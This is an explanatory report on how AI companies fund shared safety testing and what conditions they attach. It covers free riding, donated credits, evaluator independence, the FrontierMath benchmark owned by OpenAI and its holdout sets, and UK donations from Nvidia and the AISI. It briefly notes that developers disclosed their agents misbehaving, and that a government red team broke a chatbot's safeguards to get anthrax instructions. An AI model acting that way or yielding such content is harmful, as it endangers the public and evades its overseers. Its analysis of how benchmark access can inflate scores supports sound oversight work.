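# Private funding of shared AI safety infrastructure and the conditions attached to it

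## Why AI companies pay for shared safety testing, and what they can ask in return

Shared safety infrastructure means the facilities, benchmarks, tools, funds and organisations for testing AI that serve others besides the firm that pays for them. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI models. An evaluator is an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. A public testing institute does similar work for a government, to give it what the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls "an empirical understanding of the safety of frontier AI systems". A research fund collects money and grants it to people who design tests or study how models fail.

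Shared safety testing requires computing power, access to models, test data, tools for running and scoring tests, and the funding and agreements that keep the rest available, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026). Much of this belongs to the companies being tested. A frontier developer, meaning a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that builds the most capable general AI models, decides who may use its unreleased models. Chipmakers and cloud companies own the computing hardware.

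*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that frontier developers largely control what outsiders test, who does the testing, who pays and what the public can read. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes access through one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public. Both papers have authors who work for evaluators and would gain from stronger access rights, so the papers' remedies call for more caution than their descriptions of who controls testing and access.

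A company has no obvious reason to pay for safety tests that may embarrass it and that its competitors can use for free.

### The free-rider problem

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from people who have not paid. A published method for catching dangerous behaviour in AI models comes close, since any company can apply it without using it up. People who benefit from such a good without paying are called free riders. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists free riding on other firms' safety spending among the reasons why measures that everyone favours fail to happen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds a reason specific to research: whoever does the work bears the cost at the start, while much of the benefit goes to others. The paper concludes that firms probably do too little exploratory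 safety research, but it does not measure the shortfall.

Suppose a testing facility costs $100 million and is worth $40 million to each of five firms. Together they value it at $200 million, twice its cost. No firm will build it alone, since it would lose $60 million. If all five pay $20 million, each gains a net $20 million.

If one firm withdraws, the other four must pay 25 each. Each still gains 15, so they may well carry on. The firm that left then gains 40 without paying, twice what it gained as a member, which gives every remaining member a reason to leave too.

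| Firms that pay | Share of each payer | Gain of each payer | Gain of each firm outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 20 | none outside |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 | −10 | 0 (facility closes) |
| 1 | 100 | −60 | 0 (nobody builds it) |

On these figures, the group can shrink to three firms and stay at that size, because each of the three knows the facility would close if it left. This assumes that the firms all know the figures and believe one another. In practice, each firm has a reason to wait, hoping to be one of the two that don't contribute, so the facility may never open even though all five want it.

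The figure of 40 for a firm outside the group is an extreme case. Members can restrict access to a laboratory and its software, so an outsider would usually get less. But they can't stop outsiders from benefiting from published findings, or from the public confidence an industry earns when it looks well inspected.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all listed OpenAI as their affiliation at the time, examined the same problem for AI development in general in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They expected low exposure to help firms cooperate, meaning that a firm loses little if it does its part and the others do not. In the example, a contract that binds nobody until all five firms have signed protects whoever signs first. Large shared losses also help. If an accident at one firm would lead to harsh rules for all of them, the facility may be worth 60 to each,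 and two firms could then afford it between them.

Another way to address free riding is to offer a benefit only to those who pay. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall that after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An association can refuse to insure non-members, even though published advice on boilers helps everyone.

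A condition, meaning any term attached to funding, can give an AI company a private reward for funding a shared testing facility, but it can also make the facility less useful to other companies. Suppose a facility costs 100 and is worth 40 to each of five firms. If one firm values owning it, or using it first, at another 65, that firm gains 5 by paying the full cost alone. But if those privileges reduce the facility's value to each of the other four firms from 40 to 10, the total gain is 45. It would have been 100 if the five firms had split the cost equally and none had special privileges.

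A government can also compel firms to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers compulsory insurance through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A law requiring frontier developers to join one would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research.

### What firms give

Money is the simplest contribution, whether as a fee to an evaluator, a grant, or a payment into a pooled fund. In a pooled fund, one body holds and spends money from several firms so that none of them pays its own evaluator directly. Companies can also contribute in kind, by providing computing power, model access or staff time. In-kind contributions include credits, which are prepaid allowances to use a company's models or computers and are usually valued at list price.

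Model access ranges from the service any customer can buy to an unreleased version without safety filters. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, requests the unfiltered version to see what a model could do if someone got round the filters. Staff time can mean engineers who set up a test, or co-authors. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, designed Uhura, a benchmark of science and truthfulness questions translated into six African languages. Adan and colleagues report that OpenAI gave free credits and that several co-authors worked for OpenAI, whose models were among those tested.

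In-kind gifts such as credits are hard to value because their list price, their cost to the giver and their value to the recipient can all differ. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator credits and announces the gift at its list price of $1 million. Serving the requests costs the developer $300,000 in electricity and wear on its machines, which is the figure in its accounts. With its own cash, the evaluator would have bought only $400,000 worth, which is the gift's value to it.

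The middle figure also depends on how busy the developer's machines would otherwise have been. If paying customers would have filled them, the developer gives up nearly $1 million in sales, and the list price is close to the true cost. If the machines would have stood idle, the cost may be little more than the electricity. Outsiders cannot tell which case applies unless they know how busy the machines were. Expiry dates lower the cost further, because credits that expire unused cost the developer nothing.

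Credits also cover only some expenses. Suppose the facility in the earlier example needs 60 for salaries and 40 for computing, and three of the five firms each pay their share of 20 in credits. The facility still receives 100 in total, but only 40 of it is cash, so it is 20 short on salaries. The other 60 is in credits, which is 20 more than it needs for computing, and some of those credits may be usable only on the models of the firm that gave them.

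### Why they give

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says that outside assessments may help developers by confirming a safety claim, making the methods more independent and supplementing their own expertise. For example, a software company has good reason to ask biologists whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon. These reasons are plausible but may be incomplete, since an association of developers is unlikely to list less flattering motives.

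Askell and colleagues discuss reputation at length as a motive. Unsafe products can cost a company its customers, bring lawsuits and invite regulation, so a company that looks far enough ahead should want safe ones. But buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, and harm to people who never bought the product may cost the company nothing. Askell and colleagues thought that the usual incentives looked weaker in AI than in other industries. They treated the assumption that companies care only about profit as a worst case, and doubted that it was true. A test by an outsider partly makes up for what buyers cannot see, but unfortunately the outsider only has to look independent for the test to help the company's reputation.

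Companies may also pay for shared testing to gain a say in standards. Whoever supplies the early tests influences what everyone later measures, and legislators tend to borrow existing methods. Kalkar and colleagues point to a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled biological weapon that could kill 50 or more people. They object that this puts a developer's agenda ahead of smaller, far more common harms. There is a fair case for guarding against the worst outcomes first, and proposing a bill is lobbying rather than funding tests. But their warning about regulatory capture, in which a regulator or testing body comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public, applies to funding too. A body that relies on developers for its money, models and test criteria could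 be captured through any of the three.

AI companies also fund shared testing because they hope to avoid regulation, or at least to shape it. A working voluntary scheme gives legislators a reason to wait, and if they act anyway, its members can offer the scheme as a model.

Outsiders cannot observe these motives directly, but each makes some terms more attractive than others. A firm that wants better tests will ask for detailed results. One that mainly wants a good reputation will care about the announcement and about seeing the report in draft. One that wants influence over standards will ask for a seat on the board.

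### Six questions to put to any arrangement

A deal's terms are therefore a better guide than its stated purpose. Most of what a funder can ask for falls under six questions.

- Purpose: what may the recipient spend the support on, and who chose the subject? A funder that pays only for tests of cyberattacks has shaped the findings before anyone runs a test, even if it never reads a draft.
- Ownership: who owns the test questions, the software and the results afterwards? An owner can license them, sell them or keep them from competitors.
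- Access: who may use the facility, and who sees the questions? A developer that has seen a test can train its model on it. SecureBio forbids this, and it also keeps a holdout set, questions that no outside party sees, so that it can check for a suspicious gap between scores on the two sets.
- Employment: who hires, pays and can dismiss the people doing the work? Koivula and Tlaie add shares and future jobs to the list, since an evaluator's staff may hold equity in a developer they used to work for, or hope to work for the one they are testing.
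- Publication: who may publish what, and after whose review? A redaction right lets a funder have material removed from a report before it appears. SecureBio allows developers to identify confidential business information for removal, but gives them no authority to hide poor performance.
- Renewal or exit: how long does the support last, who decides whether it continues, and what happens to the work if one side leaves?

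Funding conditions can require openness as well as impose restrictions. For example, the Lacuna Fund, whose backers include the Rockefeller Foundation and Google's charitable arm, requires the projects it supports to release their data and results openly.

The conditions of many programmes are hard to find. Adan and colleagues looked up the published terms, as of December 2025, of the programmes that supported African evaluation projects. OpenAI's programme for researchers gave support project by project, and any new application was at the company's discretion. Anthropic's also required a new application, and Amazon's cloud credits ran in twelve-month cycles. None of the commercial programmes had published its rules on what researchers may publish. This doesn't prove censorship, and several projects that used these credits published their results, but readers of those results cannot check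 what the researchers had agreed to.

### Financial, editorial and operational independence

It is useful to distinguish three kinds of independence in an evaluator. An evaluator is financially independent if no firm it tests could force it to close by ceasing to pay. It is editorially independent if its own staff choose the methods, draw the conclusions and decide what to publish. It is operationally independent if it can run its tests, and repeat them the next year, without relying on models, machines or permission that a tested firm could withdraw.

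SecureBio asks companies to cover the cost of some assessments and takes no money for others, so it is not fully independent financially. It says it keeps its editorial independence through rules that payment never depends on the result, that its staff control the analysis, and that its public reports disclose the funding. Even with these rules, SecureBio could still face the pressure that Koivula and Tlaie describe, where an evaluator comes to rely on repeat contracts from one company. They note that such ties have tilted financial auditors towards the managers who hire them.

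Evaluators funded from other sources can still depend on AI developers for access to their models. The UK AI Security Institute is publicly funded, but developers cooperate with it voluntarily, as an opinion column in Mint pointed out in September 2026. METR, a Californian evaluator, refuses developers' fees but accepts model access and credits from them. Both organisations can lose the means of testing a model even if their income is unchanged.

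An institute can also have editorial or operational independence without having both. In July 2025 the national AI safety institutes ran a joint test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore's ran them on its own platform with its own scoring guides. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed. Adan and colleagues, who assembled these records, caution that the documents do not show whether an institute chose its role or had to accept it.

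Adan and colleagues also compared twelve African evaluation projects. Researchers who controlled the design of a test but not the resources it ran on reached partial independence at best. The two projects rated high on independence controlled both. One of them, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, used about 20 hours of processor time funded by a Hewlett Foundation grant, so the sums need not be large. They acknowledge that the link between controlling resources and independence is partly built into their definitions, since they count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence, and that twelve cases are too few to support a statistical claim.

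A disclaimer on a report usually covers only editorial independence. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, acknowledges Google's support in its study of how to give outsiders secure access to frontier models, and adds that the views in it are not necessarily Google's (RUSI, 2026). Readers can learn from such a note who helped and who is responsible for the opinions, but not whether the help came as cash or credits, whether the funder could comment on a draft, or whether the next study depends on the funder's goodwill.

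## A mathematics benchmark paid for by OpenAI: FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist days. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, built it with money from OpenAI, which owns the main set of problems and can read most of the solutions. Epoch launched the benchmark in November 2024 without naming its funder. The public learned of OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had set a record on the test.

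FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but people use such tests to judge how fast AI is advancing and when it might become dangerous. Epoch has also published many of the terms of its deal with OpenAI, which is unusual for a developer and an outside tester.

### What OpenAI paid for

The main terms appear in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any company's model on them, including OpenAI's, and publish the result, whether good or bad. It may not show the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved.

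Epoch AI did not need OpenAI's money to stay open. *Funders*, a list on Epoch's website, shows that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, had given it about $13 million by April 2024, before work on FrontierMath began. A reader of the internet forum LessWrong roughly estimated from Epoch's job adverts that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make, with fees of $300 to $1,000 a problem. That is small compared with Epoch's grants, but the benchmark may well have depended on OpenAI. Epoch approached several possible funders before it agreed terms with the company, and Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid only for a pilot.

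The holdout set was weaker than SecureBio's, which no outside party sees. Epoch planned to give OpenAI the questions for 50 problems and withhold only the solutions. Epoch AI's later *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the main set has 290 private problems and ten public ones, and that OpenAI has all 290 private questions and the solutions to all but 53 of them.

A developer that has only the questions can still prepare for them by paying mathematicians to solve them, or by running its best model on each one many times and keeping the most common answer. There is no evidence that OpenAI did either, but withholding the solutions would not have prevented either.

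### From the launch to the apology

Epoch hired Elliot Glazer, who had recently finished a doctorate in mathematics, to work on the project in September 2024, according to Scientific American. More than 60 mathematicians contributed. They signed non-disclosure agreements, and to prevent leaks, Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or enter them in shared online editors. The Decoder reported that most of the mathematicians believed only Epoch would use their work.

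On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved just over 25% of the FrontierMath problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, a fifth version of the FrontierMath paper thanked OpenAI for its support, which the first four versions had not mentioned. Epoch had asked for permission to name OpenAI before the November launch, but received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch still did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could read them.

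In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not known who was paying for the benchmark. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in the comments. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing either the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have refused to sign without the right to tell its contributors.

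Epoch later clarified that its contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, which put more of the blame on Epoch itself. It had told some contributors, without naming the company, and had left many others unaware. OpenAI's condition therefore explains why none of them heard its name, but not why many did not know that any AI company was involved.

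The first apology was also misleading about the holdout set. Besiroglu described it as a safeguard that let Epoch verify results independently, but at about the same time Glazer wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. So when OpenAI announced its score, Epoch had no finished holdout set to check it with.

OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. Several readers urged Epoch to get it in writing. One contributor doubted that this would reassure anyone, because outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept its word, and developers sometimes train on test questions without noticing. Another reader answered that a written promise would at least expose OpenAI to more legal risk if a whistleblower revealed a breach.

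Epoch promised to tell every contributor about industry funding and access to the data before they took part, and to publish the same information without waiting to be asked.

### Why OpenAI's o3 score was more than twice Epoch's

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025). Later models have far outscored both that result and OpenAI's own figure for o3, but the gap between the two shows how much a funder can gain from running the test itself.

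OpenAI had disclosed how it got the higher number. Mark Chen, its head of research, said that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computing on each question, Candid.Technology reported. The results OpenAI published in December also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana, but the headlines used the higher one.

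Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. It may have given the model more computing power. It also tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. Crouse adds that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of o3.

The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If all 180 were also in the larger set and o3 failed every added problem, it would score 15.5% on 290. The new problems would then account for at most 9.5 of the 15 points. The rest would have to come from differences in the model, the scaffold or the computing power, or from luck.

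Other test results suggest that such differences can be large. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, measured 76% for the prerelease o3 with limited computing and 88% without the limit. On FrontierMath, a smaller model, o3-mini, scored 20% with eight tries at each problem and 32% with a Python tool, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch's limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem was also tight in early 2025, and Epoch raised it tenfold that November because models kept reaching it.

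Epoch's lower score is also weak evidence against the worst suspicion, which is that the public o3 had memorised the solutions. OpenAI had the solutions to most of the problems Epoch used, so a model that had memorised them should have scored far above 10%.

### How seeing the questions could raise a score

The crudest way is for a company to add the test's questions and solutions to its training data, which makes the model more likely to produce those solutions when given the same questions. FrontierMath is vulnerable to this because it marks only the final answer, often a single whole number, so a model that has memorized the number gets full marks without solving the problem.

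A company can also train a model on imitations of the problems without copying any of them. Its staff read the problems, note which topics and tricks come up, and write thousands of similar ones. The model then does better on FrontierMath than on research mathematics in general.

Even a company that never trains on the problems can use them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose it has 20 versions, each of which would solve 10% of such problems in the long run. On a test of 180 problems, each version's score would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. If these chance errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 14% on average, and the company can announce that score for a model whose true level is 10%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because versions of one model tend to fail on the same problems.

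Frequent testing can also lead to real improvement. Commenters on LessWrong argued that this was OpenAI's main advantage, since it could try many small models on hard problems and keep whatever worked, while its competitors had to wait for Epoch to grade a finished model. A score obtained this way could be accurate, but OpenAI would still have bought a research tool that its competitors could not use, made by people who thought they were only measuring progress.

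OpenAI had not answered questions about training when Meyer wrote *'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (2025) on 21 January. A few days later Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied that the company had used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. He said OpenAI had not trained on the problems or anything derived from them, had downloaded them long after fixing its training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing which version to announce. If he was right, that rules out all four routes for o3. His account is plausible because Epoch began the project only about three months before the announcement, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

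### What a holdout set can detect

Suppose a developer has seen 200 problems but not a holdout set of 50 equally difficult ones. A model that can solve 30% of the problems, and has memorised no answers, scores about 30% on each set. If it has also memorised the answers to 40 of the 200 problems that it couldn't solve, it gets 100 of the 200 right, or 50%, but still scores about 30% on the holdout set, and the 20-point gap reveals the memorisation.

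Epoch withheld more from OpenAI when it added Tier 4, a group of 50 harder problems, in 2025. OpenAI also commissioned this extension, and it has exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. Epoch withholds the questions and solutions for the other 20. In its posts on Tier 4, Epoch describes OpenAI's access but doesn't mention ownership, although it had earlier said that funders typically own commissioned work.

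The scores below come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4* and posts on GPT-5.4. The figures for GPT-5 Pro combine two runs.

| Model and problem set | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on the holdout set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 11% (3 of 28) | 25% (5 of 20) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% (7 of 28) | 55% (11 of 20) |
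| GPT-5.4 Pro, main set | 52% | 42% |

Only the main set shows a gap that could suggest OpenAI benefited from seeing the solutions, and Epoch found that it was not statistically significant. But with 237 problems in one group and 53 in the other, the gap would have to reach about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If seeing the solutions raised OpenAI's score by several points, this comparison would probably not detect it.

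On Tier 4, all three models did better on the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen than on the 28 it had. Epoch concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's scores that there was no evidence of over-fitting, or tuning a model to particular test questions. That is reasonable, but the repeated pattern suggests that the 20 withheld problems are easier for these models, and an easier holdout set can hide an unfair gain on the other 28. A competitor's model would be a useful comparison because it has seen neither group. If it scored 5% on the 28 and 55% on the 20, GPT-5.4 Pro's 25% on the 28 would need explaining.

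Testing a model that runs on a company's computers also makes a holdout set less secret, because Epoch has to send the questions there. To test GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch entered the Tier 4 problems into the ChatGPT website by hand, so their secrecy then depended on OpenAI not keeping or reading them. Epoch took more care with a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which it ran through a separate hosting company for data security.

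### Proven advantage and lost credibility

OpenAI's proven advantage was exclusive access, which let it test its own models whenever it liked and announce a record before anyone outside could check it. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that the December score was false. Glazer said at the time that he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until finishing its own evaluation.

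Credibility suffered whether or not anyone cheated. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Fortune that OpenAI had presented o3 as closer to human-level AI than it was. He called on the company to disclose its business terms with Epoch and any direct or indirect use of the problems. Epoch kept using FrontierMath and other developers kept submitting models to it, so the economist Paul Romer overstated the damage when he wrote of the benchmark's "collapse" (Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*). But one LessWrong commenter, who didn't mind OpenAI's money or its access to the solutions, said that the concealment would stop people trusting Epoch.

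Earlier disclosure would have let mathematicians make an informed decision about whether to take part, and let readers treat the 25% score with more caution. It would not have given competitors access to the problems or produced a holdout set in time.

### Epoch's terms since then

Some of Epoch's later deals show that a developer can pay for a test without seeing it. In 2025 xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and gave Epoch computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish whatever it found. It published a score of 2% on Tier 4 and noted that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

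Epoch lists Google DeepMind among its collaborations for the 2026 evaluation of AI co-mathematician, DeepMind's system of AI agents for mathematical research. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the Tier 4 problems themselves, and that the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them during the test. The system solved 23 of 48 problems with no limit on computing, so its score is not directly comparable with those from Epoch's standard runs.

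Epoch also changed the terms for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a newer set of unsolved mathematics problems. Funders cannot get the answers early because nobody has them. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and in *FrontierMath* it commits to granting that access uniformly and giving no one exclusive rights. OpenAI is listed as a funder of verifier work in 2026. A developer that pays can still check its models more often than one that does not, but any competitor can buy the same access.

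In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the original benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. It had fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both o3 scores therefore came from a badly flawed test. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the corrected set, but the earlier counts of 237 and 28 solutions describe the original set.

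The errors probably lasted a year and a half partly because the problems were secret, so outside mathematicians could not read them and point out mistakes. Epoch could now search its old test records for model answers that match the errors in the answer key, since a model that gave the same wrong answer may well have seen the key.

Epoch's funders list includes a "FrontierMath Data Audit" for OpenAI in 2026, so the company appears to have paid for checks on the test it owns. The list names donors who gave $70,000 or more, with the amounts. It also names companies and governments that Epoch has worked with, though it may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch commits there to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a partner. It also says it invests part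 of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares. The list gives no prices for the corporate work, so it shows that OpenAI has paid Epoch for several projects but not how much of Epoch's income comes from them.

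## Donated computing power and model credits in the United Kingdom

Public money funds the UK AI Security Institute, so it can test models without a contract like Epoch AI's with OpenAI, but it still depends on developers for access. In 2026, technology companies promised large gifts to AI safety work in Britain, including computing power from Nvidia and model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of this support goes to universities, a new laboratory and outside researchers, not to the institute.

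### The institute's budget and staff

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it answers to ministers. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, announced it in November 2023, some months after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him in Downing Street how fast AI was advancing. He said in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

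Published figures for the institute's budget are easy to confuse. The 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The column in Mint put its annual budget at about £66 million, and at that rate £240 million would last just over three and a half years. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. CNA gave no period for the new money, but spread over three years it would raise the yearly budget to about £106 million. Five months before that promise, the New York Times reported £360 million of government backing, which happens to equal the sum of the £240 million and the £120 million.

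techUK, a trade body for technology companies, had formally submitted a request to the Treasury for the increase in the institute's funding, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). The industry had reason to want the increase, because the institute gives developers free security research and has no power to punish anyone.

By July 2026, the institute had grown to more than 100 technical staff and had tested over 30 advanced models, according to its parent department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). It recruits from universities, the intelligence agencies and technology companies, including the developers whose models it tests. Staff below the senior leadership earn at most £145,000 a year. The New York Times reported that many of the staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars, and that some describe the job as a "tour of duty".

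Low pay may select for people who care about the work, but a tour of duty ends, which raises the worry about future jobs that Koivula and Tlaie described. Share ownership is easier to deal with. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion, so he gave up a great deal of money to remove the conflict.

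### Access without a legal right to it

The institute has signed access agreements with the major frontier developers, but no law requires developers to sign or honour them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute's way of working depends on the developers' goodwill, and that only new legislation could change this.

The institute has had that goodwill for most of its existence. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos, which Anthropic had kept from the public because of the model's skill at finding security flaws. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute had also received Fable, a later Anthropic model,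 before its release.

In return, developers find out about weaknesses in their models that they would otherwise have to discover themselves or learn about from an attacker. The institute's red team, which attacks models as a malicious user would, broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back.

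In September 2026 the institute lost access to new models because the White House asked developers to withhold them until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access resumed after 17 days. A British law might not have prevented this. It could penalise companies that sell their products in Britain for refusing access, but the developers are American and would still have to choose between the two governments.

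The institute's access is also incomplete. Developers don't tell it how they train their leading models, and its staff sign strict non-disclosure agreements. The institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies. When its red team let The New York Times watch it get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, the newspaper agreed to withhold the model's name for safety reasons. This was a sensible precaution, but it also protected the developer from bad publicity.

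The institute has reached unwelcome conclusions despite depending on goodwill. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Outsiders see only its public reports, so they can't tell whether it words them more gently than its private ones.

### What Nvidia promised

On 14 October 2026 Nvidia announced a donation of computing power to British researchers. It valued the donation at $250 million over five years, or $50 million a year (about £37 million at the exchange rate CNA gave later that month).

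In its press release, Nvidia named Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London as recipients of "a proportion" of the donation and promised the majority to the wider British community of AI safety and security researchers. The three universities together should therefore get less than $25 million a year, and everyone else more than that. Nvidia did not name the AI Security Institute as a recipient. Press reports gave the impression that the donation was for the three universities. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia's $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, wrote that the computing would support research at those universities, and CNA named the same three.

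The donation consists of computing time and includes no cash for researchers. Nvidia will pay for time on machines in Britain owned by its "cloud partners", companies that rent out computers built on Nvidia chips. A university that wins an allocation must still fund the salaries of the people who use it. Because the partners buy Nvidia's products, some of what Nvidia spends may return to it as orders for chips. The cost to Nvidia will depend on the price it agrees with the partners. At the time of the announcement, it had not chosen them or settled the commercial terms.

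Researchers may use the donation only for work on the safety and security of AI agents. It is unclear how tightly this restricts them. The Oxford laboratory, BOLD, works on helping AI systems to learn, adapt and operate alongside people. The one at University College London, SOFAIR, explores new open-source designs for AI models. Both could include safety research, but both sound at least as much like attempts to build better AI. Whoever approves the projects will decide what counts as safety. Nvidia did not say in its announcement who that will be, or give any terms on publication or ownership of the results.

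The $250 million is also a statement of intent, not a contract. In the same press release, Nvidia warned investors that the programme's value, timing and delivery could differ from its expectations. Companies listed in the United States attach such warnings to most announcements, so this one doesn't suggest bad faith. But a laboratory that plans five years of experiments around the donation risks receiving less than it expected, or receiving it late.

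### Could Nvidia's tools shape the benchmarks?

Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Koopman that researchers who work mainly with one supplier's tools may produce benchmarks that reflect those tools. Nvidia expects some of the research to use two of its products, OpenShell and Sentry. OpenShell is a runtime, software that runs an agent and limits what the agent can do. Sentry is a reference design, a template for building a system.

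A runtime could affect a safety score even if nobody intended it to. Suppose researchers give two agents the same tasks and count the forbidden actions each one completes. Agent A attempts 40, with 35 going over the network and 5 involving local files. Agent B attempts 20, with 5 going over the network and 15 involving files.

| What the runtime blocks | Completed by agent A | Completed by agent B | Agent that looks safer |
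|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | B |
| Forbidden network actions | 5 | 15 | A |
| Forbidden file actions | 35 | 5 | B |

The agents behave identically in all three rows, but the ranking changes. If one runtime becomes the usual place to test agents, its particular strengths become part of what counts as a "safe" agent. Its maker can then advertise that agents are safest on its software and cite the benchmark results as support.

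These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown that OpenShell distorts anything. The programme has not yet produced a benchmark. Nvidia describes OpenShell as open software, so other people should be able to inspect it, and the announcement mentions research that uses the two products but does not require anyone to use them. Researchers can also guard against the problem with little effort by counting attempts as well as completed actions and running the same tests in a second environment. They could use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, which several other countries' institutes already use.

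Britain depended on Nvidia's chips before the donation. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the University of Bristol, already runs on them. Turning down the donation would not reduce researchers' dependence on Nvidia, and it would leave them with less hardware.

The choice of subject seems to have more influence than the choice of software. Fifty million dollars a year of computing for work on agents, and none for work on other dangers, will draw researchers towards agents whether or not the benchmarks are fair. The subject suits Nvidia, which sells chips to rival developers and so has little stake in which of them scores best, but gains if businesses believe they can use agents safely. A programme on whether companies should slow AI development would suit it less. A few weeks before the pledge, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had sided with President Trump against a slowdown, according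 to Mint. Nvidia may also want goodwill with governments, as Chris Beauchamp of the trading firm IG suggested to Koopman. It announced plans to take minority stakes in five British start-ups at around the same time as the pledge.

The case for accepting the gift is still strong. Research on agents is urgent, since OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents misbehaved. Experiments on agents need a lot of computing power, because an agent may take hundreds of steps on one task and researchers have to repeat each task many times. Koopman notes that public funds would struggle to supply this much computing power. Nvidia has claimed no right to read drafts, choose results or own benchmarks.

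Bandyopadhyay wanted the institute and its parent department to insist on open publication and to tie the work to the national AI evaluation programme. Nvidia had not settled its terms when he said this, so there was still time to ask. Open publication is more important, because it would let other researchers rerun a benchmark on different software and see whether the ranking held.

### OpenAI and Anthropic's credits for a biosecurity laboratory

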